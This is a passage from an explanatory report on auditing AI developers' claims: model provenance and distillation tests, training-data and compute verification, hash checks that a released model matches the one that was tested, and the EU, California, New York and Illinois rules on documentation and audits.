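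Sceptics doubt that rival states would accept any of this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues quote US Vice President J. D. Vance, who said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the US should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Verification is meant to remove this doubt, but it can do so only if both countries let foreign devices and inspectors into their most valuable data centres and trust that the equipment isn't also there to steal their models. Shavit replies that states have accepted intrusive checks when they gained from them, as when Russia let US inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles under the START arms-control treaties. But missiles are easier to inspect without revealing much than a leading model, whose weights are themselves the secret.

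The lack of finished tools also affects what a treaty could demand. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off. Working verification would let them turn back on for permitted work. Both sides would then have a financial reason to accept taps and sensors, since billions of dollars' worth of chips would otherwise sit idle.

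## Auditing where a model came from

A treaty inspector starts from a data centre, but most auditors will start from a document. Developers often publish a model card with a new model, which briefly describes its training, uses and test results. Suppose an auditor receives a card that makes four claims:

1. The developer trained the model from random weights and did not copy it from another model or distil it, which means training it on another model's outputs.
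2. It trained the model on the named data.
3. It used the stated amount of computing.
4. The released model is the one that went through safety testing.

### Trained from random weights

A developer can support the first half of claim 1 with the seed for its starting weights and some early checkpoints, if it published commitments to them when the run began. The auditor regenerates the starting weights from the seed, compares the hashes and re-runs some of the early training. Generating the weights takes little computing, and the re-run takes only as much as the training it repeats. But showing that the starting weights were random proves little unless the auditor can connect them to the released model, so the developer also has to keep checkpoints from the rest of the run for spot checks. Commitments made after someone has questioned the model don't show that the records existed before then.

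In January 2026, the South Korean company Upstage had to publicly defend the origin of its model Solar Open 100B. Upstage was competing in a government project to build a domestic AI model, and Digital Today reports that the ministry in charge does not count a fine-tuned foreign model as domestic. The head of another startup alleged that Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he pointed to a 96.8 percent similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which help keep the values passing between layers in a steady range. The next day, Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials and called the similarity a statistical illusion.

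High similarity in these parameters is weak evidence because they are multipliers that normally start at 1 and tend to stay positive. Cosine similarity, a common measure, compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Those directions are nearly the same when both lists contain positive numbers clustered around the same value. If two unrelated models each have multipliers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, their cosine similarity is about 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 97 percent.

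Upstage could answer the accusation within a day because it had kept its records. It was one of three teams still in the project in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). An auditor would still want more than a briefing, because the logs came from the accused company.

### Comparing weights and replies

A better weight comparison relies on the hidden units in a layer having no natural order. Rearranging them, and the next layer's weights to match, doesn't change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random weights, similar units should share positions only by chance. The auditor can therefore measure how similar two models are, shuffle one model's units 999 times, and count how many shuffled versions score at least as high. If none does, the p-value, which is the chance of a result this extreme for unrelated models, is 1 in 1,000.

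*Independence Tests for Language Models*, a 2025 paper, develops tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. To check that its most robust test does not falsely flag models that started independently, the paper compares two 7-billion-parameter models trained by the same method on the same data, but with different starting weights and data order. At four points in training between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, the p-values varied widely instead of clustering near zero, so similar training alone did not trigger the test.

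If the suspect model is closed, the auditor can examine only its replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model often gives the same answers as its parent. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test checks whether the suspect agrees with the alleged parent more often than with unrelated models. Suppose the suspect matches the alleged parent on 480 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 400. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. If the comparison models are all much older than the suspect, however, any recent model might look like its parent.

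Some models have several ancestors, because developers merge models or fine-tune ones that others have already fine-tuned. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors, which should include every true one with at least a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent. A developer accused of deriving its model from the accuser's could cite the result in its defence if that model was among the candidates tested but was left out of the set.

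A developer who thinks a rival built on its model can also use the order of its own training data, because memorization fades as training goes on. If the developer shuffled its data at random and the rival's model does better on the text that came late in the developer's run, independent training is an unlikely explanation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) builds exact tests on this effect, whose stated false-alarm rate holds without assumptions about the content of the data. The developer can choose to disclose only part of the order, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests need either many tokens from the rival's model or a set of newly trained models for comparison.

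Neither kind of similarity shows who copied whom. Two related models might also descend from a third model that both developers were free to use. Dated commitments to each developer's early checkpoints can settle which model was copied, and a licence may settle whether the copying was allowed.

### Signs of distillation

A distilled model can start from its own random weights, in which case comparing weights won't reveal which model it was distilled from. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), distillation lets a developer replicate a competitor's capabilities at a fraction of the original cost, so developers have a motive to leave distillation off the model card.

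Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, tested for it in three steps:

1. They trained two groups of "shadow" models whose history they knew. One group learned from the reasoning written by the alleged teacher and the other only from reference answers.
2. They measured how well each shadow model, and the suspect, predicted the teacher's reasoning.
3. They used the shadow models' scores to turn the suspect's score into a p-value.

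The test detected every distilled suspect, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the suspects were based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This small study covered only one pair of models, and the test requires the auditor to train shadow models that resemble the suspect.

Other methods avoid some of these requirements. The one in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the suspect model's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) works when the auditor can only query the two models. It trains a mixture-of-experts model to imitate each one, then compares which experts the two imitations use for different subjects. Identifying the texts a model learned from is harder, and *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) finds existing methods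 ineffective. It proposes a score that works better, but the score is weaker on pretraining data.

A false-alarm rate of 2 percent is too high for a search through many possible teachers. If an auditor compares one honest model with 50 candidates and the tests are independent, the auditor has a 64 percent chance of making at least one false accusation. To keep the overall rate near 2 percent, the auditor should count a comparison as a match only if its p-value is 0.0004 or lower. If the p-value comes from ranking the suspect among independently trained shadow models, the auditor needs at least 2,499 of them. A chatbot's replies may also reach the public web and then other models' training data, so a real trace of a teacher does not prove that the developer deliberately distilled from it.

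A small p-value from an exact test is good evidence of a connection, particularly if the accuser committed to its records before the suspect's release. Most other results are better grounds for demanding logs, data and checkpoints than for a final verdict.

### Trained on the named data

Under Claim 2, the developer used the named data and nothing else. To show that it used the named data, the developer can commit to hashes of the data and its order before training, then let the auditor run the tests in proof-of-training-data. Showing that it used nothing else is harder because those tests can miss small additions. The developer must also reveal the data itself to the auditor for any stretch of training the auditor re-runs.

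Outsiders can check whether a model was trained on their data. Membership inference uses the same memorization effect as proof-of-training-data to test whether a particular text was in the training data. The effect on a single document is often too small to detect, so dataset inference combines many documents. Suppose training lowers the average error on a publisher's articles by a tenth of the standard deviation between articles. With 100 of these articles and 100 comparable ones that the model has not seen, the difference is smaller than the random variation between the two averages. With 2,000 of each, it is about three times as large as that variation. Running the model on a few thousand articles takes little compute. Finding a fair comparison is harder, because articles on other subjects or from later years may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

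A model's ability to reproduce long passages of a book is stronger evidence that the book was in its training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can easily extract it. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) An auditor can use extracted text to contradict a data list that leaves the book out, but failing to extract a book doesn't show that the developer never used it.

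### Trained with the stated amount of computing

The auditor can estimate the training computation from the size of the model and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The developer has to disclose all of these, along with the speed the chips sustained. For a mixture-of-experts model, it must also disclose how many parameters each token uses. For Llama 4 Maverick, counting all the parameters would make the estimate about 23 times too high.

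Both estimates use the developer's figures, and comparing them takes almost no effort. Bills from an outside cloud company or records of chip purchases make the check more independent. The developer can still leave out failed runs, later fine-tuning or the computing that produced synthetic data. Only compute monitoring at the data centre addresses these omissions directly.

Legal definitions add uncertainty too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute for the EU's AI Act. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reports that developers may use either method if the estimate is within 30 percent of the true total, and must record how they reached it. An estimate of 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations is within 30 percent of a true total of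 10²⁵, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Developers close to the threshold could therefore report a figure on the wrong side of it without breaking the accuracy rule.

### The same model that passed the tests

Claim 4 is the easiest to support because it concerns a file that exists now, not events that ended months ago. Before testing starts, the evaluator hashes the weights file and records the result. Later, the auditor hashes the file the developer has released or deployed. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical.

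The developer discloses only a 32-byte hash, and the weights can stay on its premises. A model with 400 billion parameters stored in one byte each takes up 400 GB, which a computer can hash in 200 seconds at 2 GB a second. The check works even if the developer kept no record of the training.

Hashes match only if the weights are identical, so a version compressed for cheaper serving has a different hash and needs its own tests. The commitment should also cover hidden instructions and safety filters, which change how a service behaves without changing the weights. For a closed service, the auditor must also confirm that customers get replies from the committed weights, by re-running a random sample or requiring proofs of inference. If the evaluator can't see the weights, a proof such as zkLLMPoT can show that a test score came from the committed weights.

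| Claim | Best evidence | What the developer must disclose | Cost of checking | What it could still misstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no copying or distillation | Dated commitments, re-runs, derivation tests | Seed, checkpoints, data for re-run stretches | Re-runs, many queries or newly trained shadow models | Use of another model's outputs |
| Named data | Proof-of-training-data and re-runs | Data hashes and order, checkpoints, some data | 1.3% of the training computation, plus re-runs | Small additions; where the data came from |
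| Computing | Agreement between two estimates, bills and chip records | Model design, tokens, chips, hours, speed | Little, unless inspectors monitor the data centre | Runs it left out |
| Same model as tested | Matching hashes | A 32-byte value and access to the file | Minutes | Which model answers customers, without a further check |

### What the law asks for

In late 2026, the main laws on advanced models in the EU, California, New York and Illinois mostly require documents. None of them requires anyone to repeat part of a training run or verify a proof of it.

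The EU's documentation rules come closest to the model card. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires providers of general-purpose models to document training and testing, and to give regulators the records on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reprints the annex listing the required details, which include the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained and selected it, the number of data points, the computing used and the training time. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model carries systemic risk.

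Article 53 also requires a public summary of the training content, with no exemption for open-source models. datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site, says the official template covers synthetic data from other models, including distillation, and at least the top 10 percent of scraped web domains by volume. A developer who hides distillation would have to leave it out of a legal disclosure as well as its model card. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information. An auditor can use a summary to choose which datasets to ask about, but a list of domains doesn't identify the documents used in the run.

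Article 53 lets the Commission define measurement and calculation methods so that documentation on computing and energy is "comparable and verifiable". That could lead to a stricter rule for claim 3, but it doesn't itself require anyone to check a run.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the same level of access as the provider's own staff. With that access, its experts could check claim 4 in full. The regulation doesn't list training data, checkpoints or the training cluster, but its list is open-ended, so the Commission might argue that a particular evaluation needs them.

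California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*, a summary in a database of AI laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the approach "very light-touch". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a similar framework and a report with each new frontier model. The report covers the model's release date, languages, uses and restrictions, and larger developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers don't have to describe the training data or state how much computing they used, although the act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

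The New York act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A developer who tested one model and released another with the first model's test results might break this rule, so a matching hash could matter in court. The rule would be harder to apply to a false statement about training data.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring large frontier developers from 2028 to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires such an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars financial ties between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor examines whether the developer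 followed the section's requirements and how good its internal controls are, and the report must describe the audit's method and the information reviewed. An auditor could compare hashes of the tested and released models, but the audit clause doesn't require it.

### Secrets, budgets and missing records

The Illinois bill gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Auditors could still hash a weights file or inspect a log under these limits, but re-running training would be difficult because they may not be able to take the data and checkpoints to their own machines. They could use the developer's cluster instead, but they would then have to trust the developer's hardware.

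The computation needed for an audit depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 67 million GPU-hours at the speed of the 3-billion-parameter run described at the start. If the developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each stretch between them takes 67,000 GPU-hours to repeat. Checking 29 random stretches, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching a run if one-tenth of it is fabricated, takes about 1.9 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $3.9 million, and the stretches need a large cluster to finish in reasonable time. With 10,000 checkpoints the cost falls to about $390,000, but for a model with 400 billion parameters the checkpoints would fill some 40 petabytes. An auditor with a smaller budget could use the tests that need little computation throughout the run and repeat only a few stretches, with a lower chance of detecting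 fabrication.

An auditor can't check a training run, whatever the budget, if the developer has discarded the checkpoints, seeds and data order. The Illinois bill requires developers to keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and both states require them to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. Those rules don't cover the training transcript. A contract or regulation could require commitments to the transcript during training and set a date until which the developer must keep the files.

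If the developer kept nothing, an auditor can still check claim 4 and compare the finished model with likely parents. Those comparisons may contradict claims 1 and 2 but can't confirm them. If there is no contradiction, the auditor should report both claims as unsupported rather than false.
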